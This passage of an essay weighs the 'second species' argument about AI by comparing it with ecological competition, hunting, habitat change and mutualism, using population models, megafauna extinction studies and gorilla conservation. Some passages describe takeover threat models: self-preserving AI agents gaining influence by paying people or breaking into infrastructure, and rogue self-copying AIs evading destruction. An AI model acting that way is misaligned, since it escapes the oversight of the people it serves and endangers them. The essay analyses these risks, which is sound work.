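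Unlike horses, people own land and companies, and they can vote to tax the owners of machines and share out the proceeds. A society that did this could lose most of its jobs and still feed everyone. The invasive species comparison is therefore weaker where people have a claim on resources through property or political rights than where their claim depends only on their usefulness as workers.

The needs of people and AI overlap slightly. People need food above all, and therefore farmland and fresh water. AI needs chips, buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. In 2025 it projected that this use would more than double by 2030, to just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Households and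 factories draw on the same grids, so AI already competes with people for resources to some extent. If a region cannot add power stations fast enough, a new data centre leaves less electricity for everyone else or raises its price.

AI and humans compete less for land. Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land, and data centres take up very little by comparison, although the solar farms and power lines that supply them need more land than the buildings do. The competition is most direct for capital, because money spent on a data centre cannot also be spent on houses. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by Russell that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone had invested in it by early 2025. An expected return of that size gives investors a reason to keep moving capital into AI.

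In the worked example, a small overlap protected species 2 only while its competitor's capacity stayed below a limit. With coefficients of 0.1, that limit was ten times species 2's own capacity, and with coefficients of 0.01 it would be a hundred times. For animals such a margin is nearly always enough, because the same land and climate limit the capacity of both species. AI's capacity depends on how many chips and power stations someone builds, and it could keep rising long after human capacity had levelled off. The overlap could also grow, because a much larger machine economy would need land for energy and water for cooling, which people need too.

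These figures can only illustrate the logic, since no one has measured a competition coefficient between people and machines, and it is unclear what would count as one individual AI. The equations also assume that each species takes whatever it can reach, as an invasive rabbit or weed does. A data centre, by contrast, currently depends on people to sell it electricity, under rules that a government can change, and it stops when someone cuts the supply.

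The comparison with invasive species therefore applies to an AI that can obtain resources for itself. Bengio and colleagues worry about this kind of AI, specifically agents that want to preserve themselves and so have reason to stop depending on people. They add that such an agent could gain influence before it had robots to replace human workers, for instance by paying people to do tasks or by breaking into critical infrastructure.

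## Hunting, and learning faster than prey can adapt

Richards and colleagues list hunting and over-consumption second among the ways one species eliminates another. In nature, predators rarely drive their prey extinct, even though they kill it directly rather than just taking what it needs, as a competitor does. Lions and zebras have lived together for hundreds of thousands of years because several things stop a predator from killing the last of its prey, but human hunters have repeatedly overcome all of them.

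### What stops a predator from finishing off its prey

The simplest limit is hunger. A predator that kills most of its prey has little left to eat, so its own numbers fall and the surviving prey recover. Lotka and Volterra, who devised the competition equations, also described hunting with a pair of equations, one for the prey and one for the predators:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey that no one hunts multiply at the rate r. Each predator kills a fraction a of the prey population per year, each kill supports e new predators, and predators with nothing to eat die off at the rate m. The two populations rise and fall around a balance at

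N = m ÷ (e × a) and P = r ÷ a.

Suppose the prey can grow by 6 per cent a year (r = 0.06), each predator kills a thousandth of them a year (a = 0.001), ten kills support one new predator (e = 0.1), and unfed predators die off at 10 per cent a year (m = 0.1). The populations then balance at 1,000 prey and 60 predators. If the predators become twice as good at hunting, the balance shifts to 500 prey and 30 predators. Better hunting leaves fewer of both, but in these equations the prey never reach zero, because the predators starve first.

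Prey also evolve defences, partly because of what Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1979) called the life–dinner principle. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, while a rabbit that loses one dies, so natural selection usually acts more strongly on the rabbit. Predators and prey both evolve only from one generation to the next, so neither side easily gets far ahead. In western North America, some newts carry enough poison to kill a person, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it.

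Finally, some prey live where predators cannot reach them. Gause tested this with *Didinium*, a single-celled hunter that eats *Paramecium*. In a tube without sediment, the *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. In so small a space, hunger took effect too late to save the prey. When Gause added sediment, some of the *Paramecium* stayed in it, out of reach, and multiplied after the *Didinium* starved. In the wild, prey have burrows, cliffs and distance as refuges.

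### How each limit can fail

If predators have other food, their numbers need not fall when prey become scarce, so they can hunt the prey to extinction. Suppose other food keeps 100 predators alive in the example above, however few prey remain. They kill 10 per cent of the prey each year, but the prey replace only 6 per cent. The prey population therefore shrinks by 4 per cent a year, and after about 170 years only one of the original 1,000 animals' descendants is left. In general, the prey die out whenever a × P stays above r.

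Slow breeders are therefore the most vulnerable. An elephant is pregnant for 22 months and usually bears a single calf, and even a thriving elephant population grows by only about 6 or 7 per cent a year. Hunters who killed a tenth of the elephants every year would eventually eliminate them, whereas the same rate of hunting would barely reduce a rabbit population.

Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, disappeared in this way. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741 from the Commander Islands in the North Pacific, and the last report of a living one dates from 1768. The crews who killed sea cows for meat had come for the fur of sea otters and other animals, so they did not leave when sea cows became scarce.

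Defences fail against hunters the prey have never met. Animals on islands without ground predators often show no fear of them, and many island birds cannot fly. Some animals can learn the fear quickly. In *Recolonizing Carnivores and Naïve Prey*, Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) studied moose that had lived without wolves for decades and reacted little to the sound of them. Mothers that lost a calf to returning wolves became wary within a single generation. A species that breeds slowly and has few survivors has less time to learn.

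Hunters can also improve much faster than their prey evolve. This point is central to the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), which develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Pinker argues that humans survive by reasoning about cause and effect to overcome the defences of many plants and animals, and by using language and cooperation to pool what they discover. A hunter who finds a trap or poison that works can teach it to the whole band within days. Prey evolve better bodies or instincts only over many generations, as the animals that have them leave more young. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years, so a thousand years spans only about 40 generations, and hunters can redesign their weapons many times within each.

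Learning also weakens the other limits. People can smoke animals out of burrows, burn their cover and build boats to reach islands. When large game becomes rare, they can live on plants, fish and smaller animals. In the equations, learning raises *a* within a lifetime, and varied food keeps *P* high.

### The loss of the large mammals

Pinker supports the argument with the extinctions that followed prehistoric people around the world, and the evidence for these has grown since he wrote. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the losses of large animals (megafauna), mainly over the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized relatives of the wombat disappeared, while plants, small mammals and sea animals lost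 very few species.

Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and came about 1,000 years ago on Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, the well-dated extinctions fall around or after its arrival. Africa and southern Asia lost the fewest species. Human ancestors had lived there longest, so the local animals may have had time to adapt to hunters whose skills improved slowly. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), the first global comparison of the losses country by country.

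The main rival explanation is the changing climate of the last ice age. Svenning and colleagues reply that the Earth had passed through many comparable ice ages without such losses. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until the last ice age. Most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many could eat a wide range of foods. Tusks also show that American mastodons were maturing at younger ages during their last thousand years, which suggests that they were not short of food.

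#### Evidence from the survivors' DNA

In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues tested the two explanations on species that survived. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent, and the pattern of differences between the copies holds information about the size of the breeding population at various times in the past. Bergman and colleagues used this pattern to reconstruct the population histories of 139 living species of large mammal.

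Bergman and colleagues first matched each species' history between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago to temperature and rainfall, then used the result to predict the last 100,000 years. The predictions held for the first 25,000 years. After that, the real populations fell further and further below them. The researchers then compared 32 models that used climate, human arrival or both. The most accurate model used only human arrival, followed by a decline that gradually sped up. They estimate that the number of large mammals in the world, including species now extinct, fell from about 1.1 billion to about 80 million. Their total weight and the energy they used fell by similar proportions, 95 and 92 per cent.

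Bergman and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. When a population splits into separate groups, its DNA can falsely suggest that its size changed, although so many different species are unlikely to have split at the same time. The periods they compare last 25,000 years, which is too long to show the effect of a short climatic shock. In the Americas, the decline began before the known arrival of people. The estimates of animal numbers are rougher than the trends because they are based on today's much reduced populations.

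#### Dissent over North America

Some researchers who study only North America give climate a larger role. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated human and animal populations from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. If hunting caused an extinction, the animals should decline as people multiply. They found this pattern in three cases, while five others fitted the effects of climate change. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, object that the usual way of adding up dates mixes real changes in population with errors in dating. In their own analysis, the declines correlated with climate but not with human population growth.

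Svenning and colleagues answer that the climate changed so often that some change is likely to coincide with a decline in any one region. The lack of a link to human numbers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a few hunters can eliminate animals that breed slowly. *An Extremely Low-Density Human Population Exterminated New Zealand Moa* (Holdaway et al., 2014) estimates that New Zealand had no more than about 2,500 people when its giant flightless birds died out.

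The worldwide evidence favours humans as the main cause of the extinctions, but it does not support the old view of a rapid slaughter. Svenning and colleagues note that people in South America killed large animals for some 10,000 years before the last of them disappeared, and that archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia. They also accept that it is less clear how people caused the extinctions than whether they did. Individual intelligence was not enough by itself, since earlier human species also hunted large animals skilfully without causing losses on this scale. Svenning and colleagues suggest that denser populations and more advanced culture made the difference.

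### Whether larger brains protected the prey

If learning made human hunters so dangerous, prey that learned better might have been more likely to survive. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) tested this on 50 extinct and 291 living mammal species in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*. Because brains do not fossilise, the researchers measured the space inside the skull, and they compared species of the same body size.

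The living species had larger brains than the extinct ones, but the size of the gap depended on the method. In a simple comparison, their brains were 83 per cent larger on average. When Dembitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between the major groups of mammals, such as primates and carnivores, the gap fell to 53 per cent. When they accounted for the whole family tree, it fell to 14 per cent. Body size was the best predictor of extinction, but adding brain size improved the prediction.

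The drop from 83 to 14 per cent means that much of the gap reflects which groups of related species died out. Ground sloths, giant relatives of armadillos and large marsupials all had small brains for their size, and they lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the animals had never met human hunters. Because small brains and inexperience went together, the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. Relative brain size is also just a rough guide to intelligence. Still, the result fits the idea that flexible behaviour helps prey to cope with a new danger, as the moose did with the wolves.

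People in a conflict with machines would have far more of this protection than mammoths had against people. A person can learn about a new danger from a stranger on another continent and act on the warning the same day. Pinker's contrast between a hunter that learns and prey that must evolve therefore does not apply directly to humans and AI. Both sides would learn, so the relevant difference is how much faster one learns than the other.

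### Hominins and the carnivores of East Africa

If human hunting ability grew along with the brain, its effects might have begun long before *Homo sapiens*. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, looked for such effects in the fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. In that time the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500.

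Faurby and colleagues found that the extinction rate rose steeply among carnivores over 21 kilograms, such as sabre-toothed cats and bears, but did not change among smaller ones. The growth of hominin brains and the loss of forest tracked the rise equally well, while temperature and rainfall did not track it. Brain size and forest cover changed so closely together that we cannot tell from the fossils which one mattered.

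To separate them, Faurby and colleagues measured how the share of large species among carnivores in present-day Africa varies with rainfall, temperature, forest and human activity. From those relationships they calculated that past changes in climate and vegetation should have left the share of large carnivores almost constant. They conclude that hominins were the only plausible cause. Early hominins need not have been great hunters, because they could have driven carnivores away from their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, leaving them less to eat. That would make this partly a case of competition. The comparison with modern Africa is the weakest step, because the effects of today's farms, roads and guns are weak evidence of what small-brained hominins could do.

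The fossils of large plant-eaters, by contrast, suggest that early hominins did not cause their decline. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, studied East African communities over seven million years and found a steady decline in the largest herbivores that began about 4.6 million years ago. Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018) reports that the only known hominin of that time was *Ardipithecus*, which had a small brain and no stone tools and at best hunted small animals, as chimpanzees do. The extinction rate did not change significantly when hominins began to butcher animals with stone tools about 3.4 million years ago, or when *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.9 million years ago. The researchers instead attribute the decline to falling carbon dioxide, which helped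 grasses replace the trees and shrubs whose leaves many of the lost species ate.

Both studies could be right, since one concerns carnivores and the other herbivores, and hominins could have stolen food from the carnivores without being able to kill the herbivores. But in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reviewed the arguments about both groups and found no compelling evidence that any hominin before *Homo sapiens* reduced Africa's diversity. Hominin brains grew over millions of years in which much else was changing in the same direction, so a correlation between brain size and extinctions is weak evidence that greater intelligence caused them.

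### Chimpanzees and red colobus monkeys

Chimpanzees are intelligent hunters, and at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, they have depleted their preferred prey, red colobus monkeys. The Ngogo chimpanzee community is the largest on record, and its members hunt in groups. *Primate population dynamics over 32.9 years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* compares counts from repeated walks along the same forest path. Red colobus numbers fell by an estimated 89 per cent, an average of about 6.5 per cent a year, while observers met chimpanzees more often. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the chimpanzees and calls it apparently the first documented case of its kind among nonhuman primates.

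Other evidence also suggests that chimpanzee hunting reduced the red colobus population. *Chimpanzee-red colobus encounter rates show a red colobus population decline* (2013) notes that the monkeys' food supply had not obviously changed. *Influence of chimpanzee predation on the red colobus population at Ngogo* projects the population from birth and death rates and finds that the monkeys could not sustain their losses to chimpanzees. According to Scientific American's *Ugandan Chimpanzees May Be Hunting Red Colobus Monkeys into Extinction*, the chimpanzees killed many young monkeys that had not yet bred, and the number of chimpanzees rose by 53 per cent.

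The chimpanzees live mostly on fruit and can hunt other animals, so hunger did not limit them as red colobus declined. Their hunting of red colobus peaked in 2002, and other prey have since made up a larger share of their kills. *Primate population dynamics in Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* (2023), which extends the record to 47 years and 3,531 walks, confirms the large fall in encounters with red colobus. Encounters with most other monkeys held steady or increased.

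The monkeys have declined at Ngogo, but the species survives elsewhere, so the case does not contradict Richards and colleagues' statement that they know of no nonhuman species that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. It does show that nonhuman hunters can also overcome the limit that hunger sets.

### Predators that people introduced

Taken literally, the statement is wrong. In *Invasive Predators and Global Biodiversity Loss*, Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016) linked 30 species of predatory mammals that people had carried to new places, including cats, rats, dogs and pigs, to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These were 58 per cent of all modern extinctions in the three groups. Cats played a part in 63 of them. In the mid-1890s, for example, cats that arrived with a new lighthouse helped to eliminate Lyall's wren, a tiny flightless bird, from Stephens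 Island in New Zealand, the last place it lived.

It is hard to compare a cat's intelligence with a wren's, as it is with any mammal and bird. But few people would doubt that cats and dogs are more intelligent than lizards, which are also among their victims. Dingoes may be another example. Svenning and colleagues note that the Tasmanian devil and the thylacine, a wolf-like marsupial, vanished from mainland Australia when people introduced dingoes, but survived in Tasmania. Dembitzer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that dingoes won partly because they had larger brains.

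People moved the predator in all of these cases. The narrower claim that no nonhuman species is known to have eliminated a less intelligent one without human help may well be true. It is hard to know how much weight to give that claim, because predators sometimes reach new land by themselves, but fossils rarely show what killed the last members of a species millions of years ago.

The brown tree snake is better evidence for another claim by Richards and colleagues, that superior intelligence does not decide extinctions. The snake reached Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Julie Savidge (1987) showed that birds disappeared from one part of the island after another as the snake spread. Most native forest bird species are now gone from Guam, and one, the Guam flycatcher, is extinct everywhere.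 The Mariana crow, from the same family as ravens, survives only on the neighbouring island of Rota.

No one has tested the snake and the crow on the same problems, but nothing suggests that the snake solves problems nearly as well as crows do. The snake arrived by cargo ship among birds that had evolved without any predator like it. It climbed to their nests at night, and it could live on lizards when birds became scarce. These advantages let it escape the limits on predation that humans escaped through intelligence.

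### Boudry's argument from predators and parasites

The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses the limits on predation to argue that even a runaway AI would probably not end humanity. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he considers AI systems that have escaped human control and copy themselves from computer to computer. He thinks they would evolve to evade attempts to destroy them, as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and would be very hard to eliminate completely. But he expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them. To kill everyone, a rogue AI would have to improve too fast for anyone to respond, which he finds implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all of their prey. Boudry repeats the argument in *What Does AI Want?* and adds that viruses often become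 less lethal over time.

The rule is generally true in nature, but only while the limits behind it hold. Parasites break it for the same reason as predators. A chytrid fungus that attacks the skin of frogs survives on species that tolerate it, so it does not die out with its more vulnerable hosts. *Amphibian Fungal Panzootic Causes Catastrophic and Ongoing Loss of Biodiversity* (Scheele and colleagues, 2019) linked the fungus to the decline of 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90, though other researchers dispute the count.

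It is also unclear whether a rogue AI would decline with its prey, as lions do when zebras are scarce. Once such a system could maintain its computers and power supply without people, a fall in the human population would not reduce its numbers.

Boudry admits in a footnote that humans are an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction. He describes that contest as one between a uniquely intelligent species with technology and animals that were large and dumb. His explanation is reasonable, but it limits the rule to contests without such a gap, and a gap like that is what worries people who fear superintelligent AI. The human exception is more relevant to their question than the thousands of predators that fit the rule. It also weakens the claim that only very rapid improvement could be fatal, because human hunters took thousands of years to eliminate many of their prey.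 They won because they improved faster than the prey could adapt.

Boudry answers that rogue AIs, unlike prehistoric hunters, would face opponents of their own kind, because people would have obedient AI systems to hunt them down. He expects these systems to be obedient because people select AI for such traits, much as breeders do with dogs. This argument does not depend on the rule about predators and is better than it, because mammoths had no ally that could invent weapons as fast as people could.

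The history of computer viruses supports it only in part. Attackers and defenders have held each other off for decades, but both were human and had similar abilities. Defending AIs could protect people in the same way only if they were about as capable as the rogue ones, detected them in time and remained on the human side. Prehistoric extinctions offer no evidence on whether they would meet these conditions, since none of the prey had such defenders.

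## Habitat change and deliberate protection

A species can also eliminate another by changing the other's habitat, without hunting it or eating its food. The Late Devonian plants that Richards and colleagues cite are an example.

### Land plants and the Late Devonian extinction

The Late Devonian mass extinction, about 372 million years ago, removed around 80 per cent of sea animals in at least two pulses. At the time, the first trees with large, deep roots were spreading inland. One hypothesis is that the roots broke up rock and released phosphorus, which rivers carried to the sea. Phosphorus fertilises algae. When a mass of algae dies, the microbes that decompose it use up the oxygen in the water, and animals that cannot move away suffocate. Burying so much dead algae in the seabed also takes carbon dioxide out of the air, which cools the climate.

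Geologists long had no direct record of phosphorus in the ancient sea. *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change* (Dodd, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one, based on measurements of phosphate trapped in limestone and similar rocks. At Late Devonian sites in Australia, China and Nevada, phosphorus rose around the first pulse of extinction and peaked close to the start of the second. It rose again after the second pulse, but no extinction followed, so extra phosphorus was not always enough to cause one.

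The source of the phosphorus is also unclear. Volcanic eruptions could have released it by warming the climate and making rock weather faster. But eruptions large enough to do this alone should have warmed the planet by several degrees, and most temperature records show cooling. Sediments in Greenland link surges of phosphorus to deep-rooted trees, but the largest surge came in the second half of the second pulse, too late to have started that pulse. Plants and volcanoes together fit the evidence better than either does alone.

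One version of the plant hypothesis, that forest fires started the loss of oxygen by washing nutrients into the sea, now looks wrong. In *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that chemical traces of burning in a Tennessee shale, sampled every centimetre, increased only after the loss of oxygen had peaked. They suggest that the burial of carbon gradually raised the oxygen in the air until large fires could burn.

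Richards and colleagues call plants *a* cause of the extinction, and this cautious wording still looks reasonable. The example shows that a species can destroy others without intelligence, but intelligence could still make a species more destructive. Rivers can flood a valley without any intelligence, but engineers can choose which valley to flood and do it within a few years. To find out what intelligence adds, we would have to compare more and less intelligent species that are otherwise alike.

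The example is also a problem for anyone who uses it to reassure people about AI, because the trees had no intentions and still killed fish as a side effect of growing.

### Why a species can die out before its habitat is gone

An animal's habitat does not have to disappear completely for the species to die out. A standard model in ecology, which Richard Levins introduced in 1969 and others extended to cover habitat loss, shows why. It divides a landscape into many patches. The species sometimes dies out in a patch through bad luck, and animals from other patches sometimes recolonise it:

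dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here p is the share of all patches that the species occupies, D is the share that someone has destroyed, c is the rate of colonisation and m is the rate at which local populations die out. The species settles at

p = 1 − D − m/c.

Suppose c is 0.1 a year and m is 0.04. In an untouched landscape the species occupies 60 per cent of the patches. If farmers clear 30 per cent of them, it settles at 30 per cent of the original number. If they clear 60 per cent, it dies out, although 40 per cent of its habitat is still intact, because the remaining populations are too few to replace the ones that fail.

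Extinction can also come long after the habitat loss that causes it. If farmers clear 65 per cent of the patches and then stop, a species that is already scarce declines by only about half a per cent a year, so it takes roughly 140 years to halve. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) called this delayed loss an "extinction debt". In their model of many competing species, the best competitors can be the first to disappear, because they are poor at reaching new patches.

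### How far people have changed the balance

A group's biomass, the total weight of its animals, is a rough measure of how much of the world's resources the group uses. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) draws on estimates by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023). It puts the total for living mammals at about 1.1 billion tonnes, of which humans make up 36 per cent, livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent. Cattle alone make up 38 per cent of the total. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

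Much of this change is recent. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports a newer estimate by Greenspoon's team that the biomass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million today. Over the same period, human biomass rose by roughly 700 per cent and that of domesticated animals by 400 per cent.

The figures for wild mammals are uncertain because researchers have total population estimates for only about 6 per cent of land species and must model the rest. Critics led by Luca Santini used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 land species, more than twice the original estimate for all land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85 per cent of that weight comes from ten species and that the method gives implausibly large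 populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be about a twentieth of the weight of all mammals.

People took over existing food supplies and also expanded them with fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops. The total mass of mammals that the land supports grew several times over, while wild mammals declined.

Habitat change is the largest cause of recent wildlife loss overall. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022) combines 163 studies that each compared at least two causes. Changes in land and sea use rank first, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting and fishing, and then pollution. Climate change and invasive species matter significantly less than the first two. Biologists also link a large share of modern extinctions to introduced predators. This is compatible with the ranking because many of those extinctions happened on islands, whereas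 the ranking covers recent declines of many kinds, including those of species that still survive.

### Gorillas

Russell's version of the second species argument is named after the gorilla, but the condition of gorillas today varies more than the argument suggests. There are two gorilla species, each with two subspecies. The population figures come from surveys of different ages and quality.

| Subspecies | Where it lives | Estimated number | Trend | Main threats |
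|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Western central Africa, mainly Gabon and the Republic of Congo | About 316,000 (2018) | Falling by about 2.7 per cent a year | Hunting for meat, Ebola, logging |
| Cross River | Border of Nigeria and Cameroon | Fewer than 300 | Uncertain | Hunting, farms that split up the forest |
| Grauer's | Eastern Democratic Republic of Congo | About 6,800 (2021) | Down from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s | Hunting, mining, armed conflict |
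| Mountain | Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo | 1,063 (counts from 2015 to 2018) | Rising | Snares, disease, lack of space |

Habitat change is only one cause of the gorillas' decline, and it often combines with hunting. Loggers who cut a road into a forest may remove only a few trees, but hunters then use the road to reach gorillas and to carry the meat to market. Ebola has also killed many thousands of western lowland gorillas in forests that were still in good condition. The people involved want timber, meat, minerals or farmland, and hardly any of them want gorillas to die out.

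Mountain gorillas came close to extinction for similar reasons. In the late 1960s Rwanda turned a large part of its gorilla park into farms for pyrethrum, a flower used to make insecticide. By 1981 only about 250 gorillas remained in the Virunga volcanoes, the larger of their two refuges. Surveyors counted 604 there in 2015 and 2016. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the subspecies from "critically endangered" to the less severe "endangered".

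#### What the recovery depended on

The Virunga mountain gorillas needed more than parks that kept out farmers and hunters. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two sets of gorillas over about four decades. Some groups were used to people, and staff followed them daily, removed snares and called in vets. These groups grew by 4.1 per cent a year. The other groups had only the ordinary protection of the park, and they shrank by 0.7 per cent a year. Veterinary care could explain up to 40 per cent of the difference. People chose which groups to follow, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the gap is large.

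Such care is expensive, and tourists pay for much of it. Rwanda charges most foreign visitors 1,500 dollars for about an hour with a gorilla group, and passes a tenth of its park revenue to neighbouring communities. This gives the government and local people a reason to keep the animals alive. But it also means the gorillas' protection depends partly on tourism, which can collapse. The pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and a poacher in Uganda killed a well-known silverback that June.

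Legal protection helped too, but only where someone could enforce it. The Democratic Republic of Congo also protects Grauer's gorillas by law, yet they declined steeply while armed groups controlled much of their forest. Their range is also many times larger than the roughly 800 square kilometres that mountain gorillas occupy, which makes them harder to guard.

The money and the laws came from human concern, which the zoologist Dian Fossey did much to arouse. People sympathise easily with an animal with expressive hands and a family life. Their concern did not extend equally to everyone affected. When Uganda made Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had long lived there by hunting and gathering.

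#### Why most species receive less

Few animals attract paying visitors or donors as gorillas do. A rare beetle or freshwater mussel may also need a guarded habitat and regular care, but it brings in no comparable income to fund them. People who destroy its habitat, however, often make money. Dwyer, Dunne and Keating (2026), in *IPBES*, summarise a report by the intergovernmental biodiversity panel of that name, which found that more than 7 trillion dollars of finance flows directly harmed nature. One of the report's co-chairs told them that degrading nature often seems more profitable to businesses than protecting it. By comparison, *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report from the Paulson Institute and partners, put worldwide spending on conservation in 2019 at between 124 and 143 billion dollars.

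Protection also tends to come late. Governments banned commercial hunting of great whales in 1986, after industrial whaling had done most of its damage. The Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that the biomass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million today, despite a partial recovery since the ban. People could still choose to save the whales because some were left, but they can't save a species that loses its last habitat before anyone comes to value it.

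### Harm through indifference

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply this record to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They note that people have often harmed other species unintentionally by putting their own goals first. They argue that an AI could likewise harm humans without hating them, just as a homeowner need not hate an ant colony on the front lawn to destroy it. A machine's lack of motive to attack people, a common reason for reassurance, would therefore not rule out harm.

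Indifference alone does not lead to extinction, however. Homeowners have destroyed many ant colonies, but ants are still among the most abundant animals on Earth because most of them live where people have no reason to remove them. Indifference endangers a whole species when the indifferent party uses up or alters most of that species' habitat. Humans need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines don't need these in the way that people do, so an AI that ran industry on a vast scale could ruin these conditions with little harm to itself.

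People currently control that scale, so Richards and colleagues count it among their checkpoints. But people also controlled the clearing of forests, and many cleared them because they profited while others bore the damage. If the owners of an automated industry profited in the same way, they could let it harm the rest of humanity even if no machine escaped human control.

### What an AI would have to value

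An optimist can reply that humans, the most intelligent animals, are also the only ones that set aside reserves for other species, and that a more intelligent being might be kinder still. Hendrycks and colleagues list three assumptions behind the general idea that greater intelligence brings better morals: that there are moral truths reasoning can discover, that those truths favour humans, and that an AI that knows them would act on them. They doubt that all three are safe to assume. Some sociopaths understand morality and ignore it. An AI might also adopt a moral principle that is bad for humans. For example, if it aimed to maximise wellbeing, it might replace people with machines that produce wellbeing more efficiently.

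Optimists could still be right if engineers succeeded in giving AI systems some concern for people, whether or not intelligence produces it naturally. That concern would have to outweigh whatever the AI gave up by sparing them. On this view, even slight concern could save humanity, because a very powerful AI might give up little. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that could build in space would have the rest.

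Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, argues in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence would not spare humanity just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. A billionaire, he notes, will not give a stranger 77 dollars merely because it is a tiny share of his fortune. The conservation record partly supports him. Humanity could afford to protect far more species than it does, and wealth by itself has not made it do so. But where people did care, as with mountain gorillas, a small amount of money was enough to reverse a decline. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI would care about humans at all. Yudkowsky has to assume that training will leave it with practically no concern for them. The optimist has to assume that training will leave at least a little, either in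 every AI powerful enough to matter or in those able to restrain the others.

The kind of concern matters as well as the amount. Conservationists usually aim to preserve a species, and they can succeed even if it keeps only a small part of its former range. They consider a thousand mountain gorillas in two guarded forests a success. An AI that valued humanity in the same way could keep a thousand people in a reserve, treat their illnesses and decide how much land they had. Humans would then coexist with it in the ecologist's sense, but nearly everyone now alive would have lost everything. To avoid this, an AI would have to care about individual people and let their wishes limit what it does, which is more than humans have done for any wild animal.

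## Mutual dependence and whether it lasts

An AI that cared nothing for people would still have a reason to keep them alive if it could not run without them. Mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, work this way. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them have depended on each other for tens of millions of years, and neither needs any concern for the other. But mutualisms also break down, because each side would usually do better if it took the benefit and gave nothing back. How much an AI's need for people would protect them therefore depends on what stops the more capable side from cheating, and on what happens once it can get the same benefit elsewhere.

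### What keeps a mutualism stable

Partners that meet repeatedly can lose more by cheating than they gain. Suppose that helping costs c and gives the partner a benefit b, that after each meeting the two meet again with probability w, and that each keeps helping only as long as the other does. A cheat gets b once and nothing afterwards. In a standard model that goes back to Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton (1981), honest partners do better than the cheat if

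w × b > c.

If help costs 1 and is worth 3 to the partner, cooperation pays when the chance of another meeting is above one in three.

Many animals can also leave a bad partner. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer to eat the larger fish's protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that fish with several cleaners in their range tend to switch to another after a bad cleaning. Fish that can reach only one cleaner chase it instead, and it then behaves better for a while.

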